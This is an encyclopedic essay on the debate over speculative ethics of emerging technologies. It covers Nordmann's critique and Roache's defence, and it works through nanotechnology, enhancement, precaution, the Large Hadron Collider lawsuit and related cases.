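# Rebecca Roache's defense of speculative ethics about emerging technologies

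## Nordmann's case against speculative ethics

Speculative ethics is ethical discussion of technologies or situations that do not exist and may never exist. People often use the phrase as a reproach. Critics say that ethicists who assess future technologies spend too much time on problems that may never arise, at the expense of urgent ones that already have. In "Ethics, Speculation, and Values" (2008), the philosopher Rebecca Roache asked whether this criticism is fair, and she thought the critics were worrying about the wrong thing. The chief critic was Alfred Nordmann, who had attacked speculative ethics a year earlier in the same journal, *NanoEthics*.

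The dispute grew out of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics* (2011), trace the word to Norio Taniguchi in 1974 and its popularity to Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Adam Keiper's *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis in 2007, explained that by the mid-2000s the word covered two very different activities. Hundreds of companies and universities were making tiny particles and new materials, some of them already on sale in cosmetics and stain-resistant clothes. A handful of researchers were modelling Drexler's molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build things by placing atoms precisely. Enthusiasts expected a microwave-sized box to turn raw materials into laptops, and other machines to repair damaged cells and hold off ageing. The US government was spending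 about $1.4 billion a year on nanoscale research and nothing on Drexler's machines.

Officials nonetheless took the grand promises seriously. Congress required that part of the research money go to studying ethical and social concerns, including the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence. Officials at the National Science Foundation spoke of biology, computing and cognitive science converging at the nanoscale and giving people radical control over the human form. This created funding and an audience for ethicists who wanted to debate human enhancement, the use of technology to improve the abilities or lifespan of healthy people. Much of the new field of nanoethics discussed these prospects.

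Roache was then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Rebecca Roache*, her work there focused on the ethics of enhancement and new technology, and included the irrationality of popular thinking about risk. The people Nordmann criticized by name included Nick Bostrom, who founded the institute in 2005 and directed it. Nordmann's *Curriculum vitae* (2023) lists him as professor of philosophy at Darmstadt from 2002 to 2022 and as rapporteur for a European expert group that reported on converging technologies in 2004.

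### How the "if" drops out

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) describes a pattern of argument he calls the if-and-then syndrome. Someone begins with a technology that is merely possible, goes on to treat that possibility as a fact, and concludes that a consequence of the technology demands attention now.

His clearest example concerns immortality. Nordmann accepts as true and perfectly legitimate the conditional that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality from someone amounts to murder. A person can say this without expecting anyone to conquer ageing. But on Nordmann's account, this conditional is replaced by the claim that anyone who questions whether biomedical research can deliver immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder. He calls this step foreshortening the conditional. It makes a treatment that nobody has seem within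 reach, so that doubters appear to be keeping it from the dying.

Two further things have changed, though Nordmann does not distinguish them. An open question has become a judgment, and the supposed wrong is now doubting that a treatment will exist rather than withholding one. Someone can consistently accept the original conditional and reject the accusation, since doubting that a treatment is feasible doesn't withhold it from anyone. But the accusation is useful to those who make it, because it makes supporting the research a duty, however small the chance of success.

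Nordmann names nobody who made the accusation in this form. The closest he comes is a remark by Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing one by defeating ageing. De Grey was comparing two ways of saving lives, not accusing sceptics of anything. The accusation therefore illustrates the fallacy better than it shows that ethicists commit it. Nordmann takes a more ordinary example from a 1999 publication of the US National Science and Technology Council. The writer starts from the claim that nanobiology will lengthen lives, infers that there will be more people on Earth, and asks how many the planet can sustain.

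Nordmann criticizes those who discuss technology that would remove the body's limits and produce a new kind of human being. His complaint does not cover spectacles, cosmetic surgery or Viagra, which already exist and which he thinks clearly warrant ethical and political attention. These produce what he calls enhancement effects, but they leave the body as limited as before.

### Misleading forecasts

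The first of Nordmann's three objections is that foreshortening gives people a false idea of what is likely. Much of this error comes from confusing physical possibility with technical possibility. Something is physically possible if the laws of nature do not rule it out, and technically possible if people could build it. Nordmann thinks promoters of nanotechnology infer technical possibility from physical possibility without noticing that they need an argument.

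Nordmann describes several arguments that lead people to drop the "if" and treat a hypothetical technology as something to expect. In 2006, a *Guardian* columnist told readers that lives of 110 years and routine memory enhancement within three decades were not at all far-fetched, because other people were predicting still more. Others take Moore's Law, which describes the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, and apply it to all technology. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan argued that agriculture, plumbing and clothes were already attempts to transcend human nature, so enhancement would only continue what people have long done. Nordmann answers that plumbing doesn't transcend human nature, because it makes the world more manageable for people who remain as frail as they were, as a lever lets a weak person move a heavy stone. He seems right, at least in that a long history of making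 such tools is poor evidence that anyone is about to redesign the people who use them.

Nordmann's attack on Bostrom is less secure. In 2006, Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested that much opposition to enhancement may come from status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things as they are. Their test is to ask opponents about a change in the other direction. Someone who would refuse both a rise and a fall in human intelligence appears to believe that the present level is best, and ought to explain why. Nordmann objects that this reverses the burden of proof. People who warned of global warming had to produce evidence, he argues, whereas here those who decline to prepare for an unknowable future must show that they are not biased. (He makes a similar charge against Bostrom's remarks on artificial intelligence.) But opposing enhancement is different from declining to prepare for it. It is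 fair to ask opponents for reasons, because they have taken a position on the merits. Nordmann's complaint holds only for someone who refuses the discussion because nobody has shown that the technology is coming.

### Scarce attention

Nordmann argues that a forecast can waste people's time even if it misleads nobody. He writes that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that ethicists squander it when they devote it to "incredible futures" while developments already under way go unexamined. Roache made this objection her main target.

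Nordmann's chief illustration is deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes act on the brain. It lets patients with tremors or disabling depression resume a nearly normal life at the flick of a switch. It also has a disturbing power over mood, and it evokes the idea of people dependent on machines or even controlled remotely. In his view, ethicists had been neglecting it in favor of imagined machines that would read thoughts. He also argues that talk of molecular manufacturing draws attention from new materials, although few inventions of the twentieth century had larger consequences than plastics. Similarly, talk of mind-machine interfaces overshadows the radio tags and networked sensors that engineers were already using to build "smart" surroundings.

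The argument is about opportunity cost, what people give up when they attend to one problem instead of another. It depends on two factual premises, that attention to remote prospects takes attention away from present problems and that attending to present problems would do more good. Nordmann largely asserts these premises, without counting papers or comparing grants. His argument also depends heavily on the word "incredible". If a prospect has a fair chance of coming about, time spent on it is not obviously wasted, so the charge of squandering depends on the earlier charge of bad forecasting.

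### Questions nobody can answer

Nordmann's remaining objection, which does not depend on probabilities, is that it is "strictly speaking impossible to imagine ourselves as something other than we are", and that questions about the merits of radically changed humans are therefore unintelligible.

Nordmann considers the human being as a whole, with body, mind, history and purposes together, and asks what it would mean to improve the species. Perhaps there should be more people like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, but nobody can tell whether humanity would be better off that way, and Nordmann wonders whether a crowd of Gandhis and Kings would start beating one another up. A wish to play the piano like Glenn Gould is easier to understand, because everyone knows that people get better at the piano by studying and immersing themselves in it. Nordmann argues that seeking a technical substitute for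 that process treats the person as a product with adjustable features, such as strength or happiness, that can simply be increased. Philosophers can then argue about whether to adjust the features, but they have lost sight of the person whose good was at issue.

Nordmann acknowledges that he is not developing this argument in full, and he refers readers to the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy for its most forceful statement. As it stands, the argument applies to fewer cases than the other two. It may count against confident claims about minds very unlike ours, but it is harder to see how it applies to a lifespan of 110 years or a world of cheap and plentiful goods, both of which people can imagine fairly well.

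### What to ask instead

Nordmann thinks part of the trouble with speculative ethics is that it asks what the future will bring and whether it will be good. There seems to be no standpoint from which to judge this. Ethicists could appeal to a fixed human nature, which history makes implausible, or to the present state of things, which by hypothesis will have passed. They could also tell future people what is good for them, or refuse to judge at all. Nordmann finds all four positions untenable, and would have ethicists ask instead why anyone should accept a particular technological promise now.

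Put that way, a vision of tiny robots repairing cells is a present claim on money and attention. Ethicists can ask how credible it is, whether it would solve a problem that people acknowledge, and what criticism of current life lies behind it. Nordmann calls this vision assessment. To find the visions that matter, he looks for those that underlie research already being funded. Some biomedical researchers, for instance, may regard cells as factories whose machinery breaks down and can be repaired. Ethicists can ask now how that picture affects people's understanding of themselves, without first settling whether robots or better public health will do more to lengthen life.

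The programme also includes more mundane work. Ethicists can examine how honestly scientists make promises and how fairly governments distribute research money. They can also wait for real problems to arise, as when the toxicity of nanoparticles prompted a new discussion of risk. In Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, a blogger who met Nordmann in a working group on enhancement passes on his proposals that historians and statisticians examine Ray Kurzweil's thesis about exponential growth, and that a scientific academy report on whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility.

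These proposals are slightly at odds with Nordmann's claim that telling better scenarios from worse ones is not important. An academy could hardly report on molecular manufacturing without estimating what engineers might one day build, and Nordmann himself wants visions judged for their likelihood. The funding test also has an odd result. In 2007 it would have kept Drexler's machines off the agenda in the United States because they received no federal money, but the National Research Council had just called for experiments, and a single grant would have returned the machines to the agenda.

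### What Nordmann permits

Nordmann accepts the use of imagination as long as nobody mistakes it for foresight. Philosophers have always used improbable cases, such as Descartes's demon, which might be deceiving him about everything he perceived, and they take such cases seriously without believing them. Nordmann even recommends one, in which people suppose they could have any body and mind they liked and ask whether they would still choose roughly the ones they have. They may add immortality or thought-controlled machines to make the question vivid, and may learn from it what they want and who they are. It is not entirely clear how this fits with his objection about unintelligible questions, because a person who can answer must be able to imagine being at least somewhat different. Presumably he would say that the answer is information about the person choosing.

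Nordmann also accepts projections that rest on evidence of a present trend, such as the statement that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if global warming continues. This statement has the same grammar as the claims he attacks, but people used it differently. They asked whether there was reason to expect the trend to continue, and whether anyone could stop it. Those questions concern the present and the past, so evidence can help answer them, and nobody had to assume a breakthrough in basic science. Nordmann doesn't object to predictions about the distant future, provided people check the "if" before they act on the "then". The hard cases are measured trends that would require new discoveries to continue.

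### A plea for less speculation

Nordmann later made a milder version of his case with Arie Rip, a Dutch philosopher of science and technology. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) starts from a 2003 warning by three Toronto researchers that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. By 2009 there were at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports, but Nordmann and Rip found most of this work too futuristic. They attribute this partly to the boldest promoters of nanotechnology, who are the first to call for ethical debate because a debate about consequences lends credibility to the promise. They cite Roache's paper as an example of the case for early reflection.

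Nordmann and Rip also respond to the best argument on the other side. The editors of a collection on nanoethics had written that advanced nanotechnology deserved consideration even if it was a distant prospect, because its effects could be so disruptive, and that it was better to raise an irrelevant concern than to be unprepared. Nordmann and Rip reply that this overlooks the issues ethicists neglect in the meantime. For example, ethicists worried that new diagnostic tools would detect diseases doctors couldn't treat, but gave little attention to remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

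The reply identifies a drawback that the editors had left out, but it does not show that this drawback is the larger one. Nordmann and Rip also describe a field that had few serious publications in 2003 and plenty by 2009, in response to what they call a market. This growth suggests that the supply of ethical attention is not fixed. They concede that ethics has to involve speculation, but they want less of it and some way to hold people accountable for their promises.

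Keiper criticized the whole field more harshly. He pointed out that bioethicists had started with medicine and existing biotechnologies, whereas nanoethicists had started too early. He faulted them for taking their values as given and for making proposals with no practical politics behind them, such as arms control for weapons that nobody had built. He also complained of a lazy slide from current research to the imaginings of futurists, which ignores that people can imagine impossible things, that some possible things never happen, that others happen in a form nobody foresaw, and that even those that arrive roughly as expected have unintended consequences. These doubts compound, so a forecaster who gave even odds at each of three steps would have to give the whole forecast one chance in eight. Yet Keiper quoted Bertrand de Jouvenel's remark that forecasting would be absurd if it were not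 inevitable, and agreed that people have to make predictions to decide what to do now.

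## Roache's argument that ethics must consider possible futures

Like Keiper, Roache observed that people constantly think about what may happen in order to decide what to do. She concluded that ethicists have to discuss possible futures, including speculative ones. King and colleagues, who oppose most speculative ethics, set out her main argument in roughly this form:

1. Some things that may happen in the future would be very good or very bad.
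2. People ought to work out which are which, so that they can pursue the good ones and avoid the bad ones, and this takes ethical judgment.
3. So people ought to give ethical consideration to possible futures.

Roache's argument depends mainly on its second premise. Scientists can find out whether a device is feasible, but that doesn't settle whether anyone would be better off with it. People also have to judge this early, because once a technology is in general use, it is too late to decide whether to pursue it.

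Roache's conclusion is limited because it leaves open which futures people should consider and for how long. King and colleagues argue that there are infinitely many possibilities, and that to find the important ones ethicists would have to imagine and evaluate them all, however unlikely. This seems to demand too much, since a doctor doesn't investigate every known disease before deciding which ones to test for. But they are right that Roache's argument includes no method for sorting the possibilities. Her argument counts against a ban on speculation, but much less against Nordmann and Rip, who only wanted less of it.

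Roache also uses the word "ethicist" broadly, to include anyone whose job is to decide how best to prepare for future scientific developments, with or without training in philosophy. This makes her argument easier to accept, since a health ministry, for example, plainly has to look ahead. It also makes ethical attention less scarce, because there are many more such people than professors of ethics. A critic could still agree that planners should look ahead but object that the professors have written too many papers about immortality.

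### Thought experiments and plans

Like Nordmann, Roache distinguishes speculation from the thought experiments that philosophers use to test their intuitions. She acknowledges in a note that even thought experiments have critics. Wittgenstein held that people who imagine certain facts to be different may no longer be able to imagine applying their concepts. Alasdair Urquhart complained that far-fetched cases in the philosophy of mind get their force from ignorance of the science. Speculation has a further weakness, which is that it can turn out to be wrong about what may happen.

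The same story can serve either purpose. Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, describes the "God Machine", which Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined in 2012. In 2050, a computer monitors everyone's thoughts and changes the intentions of anyone about to do something grossly immoral. Savulescu and Persson used the story to argue that losing the freedom to do such things is not regrettable if the benefits are great enough. Their argument would still hold if the machine proved impossible to build, but there would be no case for funding research on it. Sven Ove Hansson's *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* (2020) similarly treats unrealistic cases as legitimate in ethical theory but potentially harmful in applied ethics.

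Roache also observes that ordinary ethical thinking often concerns events that never happen. Parents who choose a guardian for their children, for example, are preparing for something that will probably not occur, and nobody thinks they have wasted their time. So the possibility that its subject may never exist can't be a general objection to speculative ethics. Critics can reply that people know roughly how often parents die young but have no such knowledge about molecular manufacturing. This is fair, but it changes the complaint from one about the future to one about lack of evidence.

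### Guidance for science

Roache argues that trying to keep unacceptably speculative scenarios out of ethical debate would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance. On her view, as King and colleagues explain it, ethicists would be left to deal with problems that had already arisen or were about to, while scientists might put their resources into solutions that were morally objectionable or did less good than the alternatives. This reverses Nordmann's charge of squandering, because neglecting ethics can waste scientific resources.

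King and colleagues give a good example in support of Roache's argument. The Human Genome Project spent five per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, such as how employers and health insurers should be allowed to use genetic information. Much of the speculation around the project was too optimistic. In 1999 Francis Collins, who directed the US genome research institute, imagined a 23-year-old in 2010 taking a battery of genetic tests and receiving preventive drugs to match, but medicine had not got that far by then. The early ethical work still helped people write guidelines and legislation, and King and colleagues call genomic medicine "a beacon of hope" for speculative ethics. They stress that the speculation was limited in scope and that the ethicists stayed close to the science. This single case suggests that early ethical work can be useful even when the forecast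 behind it is wrong about dates.

Their main case study, cryonics, poses more of a problem for their argument than they acknowledge. Cryonics companies freeze the bodies or heads of people who have legally died, in the hope that future medicine will revive them. If revival is possible, cryonics is a very long medical procedure, and ethicists should ask whether patients can properly consent to it. If revival is impossible, cryonics is only expensive storage for corpses, and ethicists should ask whether the companies are defrauding their customers. King and colleagues suggest estimating which is more likely and concentrating on that case. This is sensible, but it makes even the ethics of an existing business depend on a judgment about future medicine.

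Still, Roache's claim about guidance is too strong as a description of Nordmann's proposal. He wanted ethicists to examine the promises and visions behind current research, which would provide some guidance. He also asked whose job it was to remind scientists that a therapeutic brain-machine interface differs from the vision of a thought-controlled machine. In a note, Roache generously takes him to want scientists to be clear about what their visions involve, which they can do while continuing to speculate.

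People can also discuss a future at length without guiding anyone's choices. Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025), in *From Nano to Quantum*, recall the findings of DEEPEN, a European project on the ethics of nanotechnology that ran from 2006 to 2009. Its researchers described a "conversational mode" in which everyone could add a concern and nobody had to make a decision that would leave some people worse off and others better off. Ethics gave the participants a common language, but the format made it harder to discover objections serious enough to stop anything. Roache's argument for thinking about possible futures before choosing assumes that somebody is making a choice.

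### Projects that began as speculation

Roache also argues that restricting debate would rule out some of our most important ethical projects. She seems to have in mind projects in which people recognize a moral problem, imagine a solution that doesn't yet exist, and set about creating it. Her examples include selecting embryos for implantation, which scientists developed in response to genetic disease, and carbon capture, which is meant to reduce global warming by trapping carbon dioxide.

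King and colleagues object that genetic disease and global warming are present problems, so opponents of speculation can let ethicists work on them. But they concede that solving a present problem may require people to speculate about possible solutions and decide which to pursue. The concession seems to matter more than the objection. Before anyone could select embryos, ethicists could describe the suffering that genetic disease causes without speculating. But a strict ban on speculation would have kept them from asking whether parents should choose among embryos, or what should happen to the rest, because the technology might never have existed.

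The distinction between present and speculative problems is also hard to maintain, because almost any imagined technology would address some present problem. Cryonics, for instance, is meant to address death. King and colleagues argue that cryonics shouldn't get priority because public health measures in poor countries are a far more reliable way to prolong life. This is a good argument, but it compares two solutions and doesn't depend on whether the problem is present or speculative.

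Roache later speculated in this way herself. In "Human Engineering and Climate Change" (2012), S. Matthew Liao, Anders Sandberg and Roache suggested that people consider modifying human beings to reduce their effect on the climate. Volunteers might take something that made them mildly intolerant of red meat, or parents might use embryo selection to have smaller children, who would need less food and energy. Climate change was already a problem and embryo selection already existed, but the proposals were about as speculative as anything Nordmann had criticized.

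Roache used antibiotic resistance to argue that focusing on present problems can be short-sighted. Bacteria may eventually become resistant to every antibiotic. According to King and colleagues, she held that this was not a current problem, because drugs could still treat the relevant diseases, but that people were right to prepare for it.

They reply that resistance was already doing serious harm, citing the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Penicillin-resistant strains complicated the influenza pandemic of 1957 and 1958, and methicillin-resistant strains (MRSA) reportedly raised mortality by 33 per cent in the influenza seasons of 2003–04 and 2006–07. The strongest evidence is a meta-analysis of 31 articles published between 1980 and 2000, which found that patients with MRSA had significantly greater odds of dying than otherwise similar patients whose infections were susceptible to methicillin.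 Another drug, vancomycin, still worked against all MRSA at the time, so resistance did harm even when an effective drug existed.

This is a good reply to the example, because the needs of existing patients were already enough to justify work on alternatives to antibiotics. It is less effective against Roache's point, because resistance to every drug would be much worse than resistance to some, and it still lay in the future. King and colleagues grant that people would be right to prepare for it even if a new treatment helped nobody now. Rueda illustrates the underlying point by noting that a headache today is less worrying than advanced cancer a year from now. King and colleagues still keep a presumption in favor of current and imminent problems, on the ground that many speculative possibilities depend on many other things turning out a certain way.

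Nordmann could also accept the antibiotic example, because people can measure the spread of resistance, just as they can measure the warming that threatens the Netherlands. So Roache's examples make a good case for looking ahead when people already recognize a problem or can see it growing. They make a weaker case for considering the prospects that started the dispute, such as Drexler's machines, where much of the doubt was about whether anyone could build them.

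### Two objections left aside

In a note, Roache says she will ignore Nordmann's complaints about inflated probabilities and unintelligible questions. She writes that neither complaint is by itself a compelling case against speculation, and that the problem of unintelligibility arguably doesn't exist, for reasons she had no space to give.

Roache seems right about probability, at least in that an exaggerated forecast is a reason to make a better one. Unintelligibility is riskier to set aside because it threatens her second premise. If people can't tell whether a radically different kind of life would be good, they can't use ethical judgment to decide whether to pursue it. This problem doesn't affect her own examples, since people who avoid a genetic disease or recover from an infection are better off by standards that nearly everyone shares.

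But a milder worry affects even ordinary futures. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, discusses work by Marianne Boenink and colleagues on how technologies change the morality by which people judge them. For instance, people may care less about privacy in a society where personal information is everywhere, and anyone who condemns that society today is judging it by a standard its members have given up. Boenink and colleagues therefore write scenarios in which technology and moral opinion change together. They describe current moral beliefs, use past controversies to work out which arguments people are likely to have, and choose the most plausible resolution.

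Brey objects that this method predicts what people will argue about, when ethicists should ask what is right or wrong. A serious problem may get no public attention because the technology is too complex or opaque for people to notice it. His objection seems correct, but it means ethicists have to judge the future by the values they hold now, and Roache gives no reason to think those values are better than later ones.

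### How to speculate

Many later writers accepted that ethicists must discuss possible futures, but argued about how they should do it. The philosopher Armin Grunwald, in an argument first published in 2010, gives speculation a place in thinking about technology but denies that it can ever be applied ethics. He calls it explorative philosophy, which examines what people can know about the future and what their visions of it mean and imply about human beings. This view would justify much of the literature that Nordmann attacked, but that literature would lose its practical authority. Roache wants ethicists to help decide which technologies scientists pursue, and explorative philosophy could at most prepare for that decision.

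Preparation may still be worth having. Johnson and Romanis (2023) argue in *The relationship between speculation and translation in bioethics* that speculation can be a first step towards practical work, or can let ethicists see a contemporary issue in a new way. Diane Michelfelder's *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011) draws on the development of environmental ethics to argue that speculation can bring out neglected values, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and raise questions that nobody would otherwise have asked. These benefits don't require an accurate forecast, but they don't much help a funding agency choose between two research programmes.

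For that, ethicists need to know how far they can rely on their assumptions. In *The value and pitfalls of speculation about science and technology in bioethics*, Racine, Martin Rubio and colleagues (2014) examined the debate about healthy people who take stimulants to think better. The drugs already existed, but the debate relied on assumptions about whether they worked, how safe they were and how many people used them. Someone who argues that stimulants give students an unfair advantage, for example, assumes that the drugs improve their performance. Racine and colleagues ask ethicists to state such assumptions, say how much weight they place on them, check them against research in other disciplines and take a broad view of the issues. An ethicist who followed this advice would find it hard to drop the "if" in the way Nordmann described.

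Brey wants ethicists to use forecasts. He warns against "idle speculation" based on mistaken projections, but grants that ethicists may have nothing firmer to work with during basic research. A cautious ethicist could consider only features that nearly every version of a technology will share. For example, people knew early on that nuclear energy would produce radioactive waste, however engineers developed it. Brey prefers to forecast particular devices and uses, such as nanoparticles that deliver drugs to one part of the body, because this raises many more ethical issues. He would take the forecasts from people who study the future systematically, using expert surveys, scenarios and statistical trends. He recognizes that the advantage of this approach depends on how reliable the forecasts are.

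Rueda groups Brey's approach with several others as anticipatory ethics, which ties ethical analysis to systematic study of plausible futures. Rueda contrasts this with speculative ethics, using that term more narrowly than Roache did, for arguments that start from a "what if" and don't try to predict, like the one about the God Machine. Such arguments are useful for theory but are poor guides to policy. Anticipatory ethics is better suited to policy, although it can cause needless alarm or make a technological future look legitimate before anyone has questioned it.

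Rueda credits Roache with pointing out that speculative ethics can motivate important projects. By these definitions, however, Roache's examples seem to belong to anticipatory ethics. Someone who asks whether a society should develop carbon capture is trying to influence what happens, and needs to know whether the technology is likely to work. Roache had the aims of anticipatory ethics but did not offer a method for it.

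Early in a technology's development, people know little about its effects. Later they know more but find the technology harder to change, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. In *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, De Jong (2025) proposes matching the kind of ethics to a technology's place on NASA's nine-level scale of technical maturity. At levels one to three, ethicists would mainly examine the visions and promises surrounding the technology, much as Nordmann recommended. From level four, they would increasingly assess its likely consequences. Quantum computers are still at the lowest levels, while some quantum sensors are nearly ready for use. De Jong allows exceptions where the consequences could be catastrophic, such as quantum computers that could defeat current security systems, but even then she wants some indication that the technology is feasible.

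This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it concedes the early stages to Nordmann, and those were the stages in dispute. It also fits poorly with Roache's claim about guidance, because scientists have already made some important choices by the time they have a working prototype.

Another response to the dilemma is to get better evidence sooner. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) observes that researchers who study speculative technologies rely mainly on qualitative methods, with no established experimental field to complement them. It proposes simulating future technologies and measuring how people behave with them. This could test some of the assumptions that Racine and colleagues want ethicists to state, although the participants would still hold present values.

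Based on past technologies, Shelley-Egan and De Jong think that writers on quantum technology are exaggerating how new its ethical issues are, as writers on nanotechnology did. Smaller and faster devices often made an old worry, such as the loss of privacy, more pressing without changing its nature. Ethicists need much less guesswork to prepare for a worse version of a familiar problem, but they may then overlook one that really is new, as Shelley-Egan and De Jong acknowledge.

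## Whether improbable scenarios deserve attention

Even with better methods, ethicists can study only a few of the futures they can imagine, so they still need a way to choose among them. They could consider only scenarios that are reasonably likely, only threats that are credible, or only outcomes that seem socially beneficial. Roache rejects all three rules. She thinks an outcome can be so bad or so good that people should prepare for it even if it is very unlikely, and that people are poor judges of both likelihood and benefit.

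### Likely scenarios

According to King and colleagues, Roache thinks ethicists would be mistaken to adopt even a lenient rule that excludes only scenarios they know to be highly unlikely. She cites a lawsuit over a particle collider and the search for a child trapped in a cave as cases in which people take remote possibilities seriously.

She also distrusts the estimates that such a rule would rely on. In a note, she observes that people's judgments of how likely something is depend partly on how desirable they find it and on whether the activity that might lead to it is voluntary, familiar and apparently controllable. Steve Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, describes a related habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic, in which people judge the size of a risk by how easily they can think of examples. A recent,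 well-publicized accident makes another seem likely, and people who are worried about that risk tend to neglect others.

These are good reasons to distrust a casual estimate, but they don't favor speculation. The best-known disaster scenario about nanotechnology came from Drexler, who in 1986 described self-replicating machines turning the world into "grey goo". It was vivid and widely publicized, so the availability heuristic could easily have led people to overestimate its likelihood. Roache also needs estimates of likelihood, because without them nobody could say whether a terrible outcome was worth preparing for.

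### Credible threats

John Weckert and James Moor proposed a different test in "The Precautionary Principle in Nanotechnology" (2007). The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action against a serious threat before anyone has proved it is real. Weckert and Moor would apply it only to credible threats. They thought it plausible that nanoparticles harm people, given what scientists know about asbestos, though there was too little evidence to call it probable. They were less sure about grey goo, because they saw serious doubts about whether machines could replicate themselves in the required way.

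Roache replies that people who follow this rule would overlook some risks that even a cost-benefit analyst would take into account. The analyst weights each option's gains and losses by their probability, so a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a good chance of a modest loss. People who prefer the precautionary principle generally want to be more cautious than this, so it would be odd for them to ignore a danger that the analyst would prepare for.

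The reply works if "credible" means "fairly probable". But Weckert and Moor seem to have meant something closer to "supported by some evidence", since they accepted the threat from nanoparticles without calling it probable. A rare accident would pass that test if engineers knew how often it happened. For most threats that fail the test, nobody has a well-founded probability, so the analyst has nothing reliable to multiply. Clarke explains this with Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people have reliable evidence for the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. Most real decisions involve some of each, as when generals estimate a strategy's chances in a war. The analyst can therefore still guess the probability, but the guess may determine the result.

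Weckert and Moor also needed some filter, because without one a strong version of the precautionary principle can forbid everything. Clarke quotes a declaration from a 1994 European conference, under which "even a small amount of doubt" about an activity's safety is enough to stop it if the worst case is serious enough. Neil Manson showed the problem with such rules using climate change. The United States might cut its carbon emissions sharply to prevent a disaster, but sharp cuts might cause a depression, then chaos, then a dictatorship. Under the rule, the government must therefore both make the cuts and not make them. A credibility test could remove this contradiction by ruling out the dictatorship as far-fetched.

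However, it is hard to say which scenarios are too improbable to consider. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, even the best-known statements of the precautionary principle raise the question of how plausible a threat has to be. Clarke notes that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits his own version to realistic outcomes but admits he has made little progress in distinguishing them from unrealistic ones.

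The case of grey goo suggests that a brief look at an implausible threat can be worthwhile. Drexler later acknowledged that nanoscale manufacturing doesn't require self-copying machines, so people can avoid the danger by prohibiting them. Somebody had to think about the scenario to find this simple precaution. King and colleagues nonetheless think the scenario probably took up attention that ethicists could have put to far better use on matters such as the toxicity of nanomaterials. Both points can be true, because a few people can work out a precaution in much less time than a whole field spends worrying about the threat.

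### Social benefit

Roache objects to concentrating on socially beneficial outcomes because judgments of benefit are highly fallible and influenced by fads, prejudice, bias and misconception. This is surely right, but fashion can influence speculation too. Rueda cites a study showing that publications on enhancement grew more in recent decades than those on any other subject in bioethics and the philosophy of medicine.

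The objection is also awkward for Roache because she wants people to pursue what is most valuable, and they would have to judge what that is with the same fallible minds. She would presumably reply that people can reflect on their values and correct some of their errors, instead of taking the current view of social benefit for granted. But someone who favors the filter could also want people to judge carefully.

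### The collider lawsuit

Roache argued that people take a very unlikely outcome seriously if it would be harmful enough, and she used a lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as evidence. Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in a federal court in Hawaii in March 2008 to delay the collider's start. Discover's *Taking Particle Physics to Court* reported that critics feared the collider would destroy the planet, for instance by creating a runaway black hole. That September, Physics Today's *Courts weigh subatomic doomsday claims against CERN* (2008) reported that neither the American court nor a European one would delay the start.

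King and colleagues call the example question-begging because it shows that the plaintiffs took the threat seriously, but not that they were right to. They liken the suit to what the philosopher Stephen Stich called a doomsday argument, which holds that people must prohibit any activity with a non-zero chance of causing an immense catastrophe. Such a principle would ban a great deal of harmless work. It would be ridiculous, for example, to ban all chemical synthesis because a new chemical might conceivably start a chain reaction that destroys the ozone layer and all life on Earth. Van der Burg, another philosopher they cite, remarks that these arguments depend more on the horror of the outcome than on its likelihood.

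This is a good objection to stopping the collider, but Roache needs only the weaker claim that someone should have considered the danger. Physicists did consider it. According to Physics World, their safety reviews ultimately rested on the observation that cosmic rays cause more energetic collisions billions of times a second throughout the universe, and leave the Earth intact. The reviews surely cost little compared with the machine, and without them people wouldn't have had this reason to dismiss the danger. So the case supports briefly investigating some frightening possibilities, but it doesn't show that ethicists should keep discussing them once they know them to be highly unlikely.

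Some people thought the danger was reason enough not to switch the collider on. In *Three arguments against turning the Large Hadron Collider on*, a contributor to Oxford's Practical Ethics blog supposed that each week of running it had a one in a billion chance of destroying all present and future goodness. If the chance of destruction is *p*, the expected value is positive only if the collider would multiply total goodness by more than 1/(1 − *p*) if it destroyed nothing. Running it for a week would therefore have to increase total goodness by more than about one part in a billion, and the contributor thought it plainly wouldn't.

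Sandberg, later Roache's co-author, replied in the comments that the laboratory may have done that much good. He added that any action has some tiny chance of ending the world, so a rule against all such avoidable risks would forbid people to do anything new, or even to try to cure a disease. Other readers disputed the numbers, which varied too widely for anyone to settle the matter by multiplying them. One thought that reasonable estimates could differ by tens of orders of magnitude. Another estimated that knowledge from the collider was at least 100 billion times more likely to save humanity than the collider was to destroy it, while an opponent of the collider wrote that the risk of destruction given in the lawsuit was closer to 50 per cent.

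### The child in the cave

In Roache's other case, which is harder to dismiss, a child is trapped in a cave, and a rescue team is available but very unlikely to find the child alive. Roache thinks people may be horrified by the suggestion that the search isn't worth the time, resources and risk of injury, because they consider a child's life valuable enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

King and colleagues reply that people may not always be right to search, and that when they are, the chance of success may have little to do with why. If parents believed that the state would abandon their children in great need, this could affect how people raise children generally for the worse, so a search may be justified even if it fails. The rescuers also have few other uses for their time, since nobody can redeploy them to build sanitation systems in poor countries, whereas ethicists have many other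 topics to choose from.

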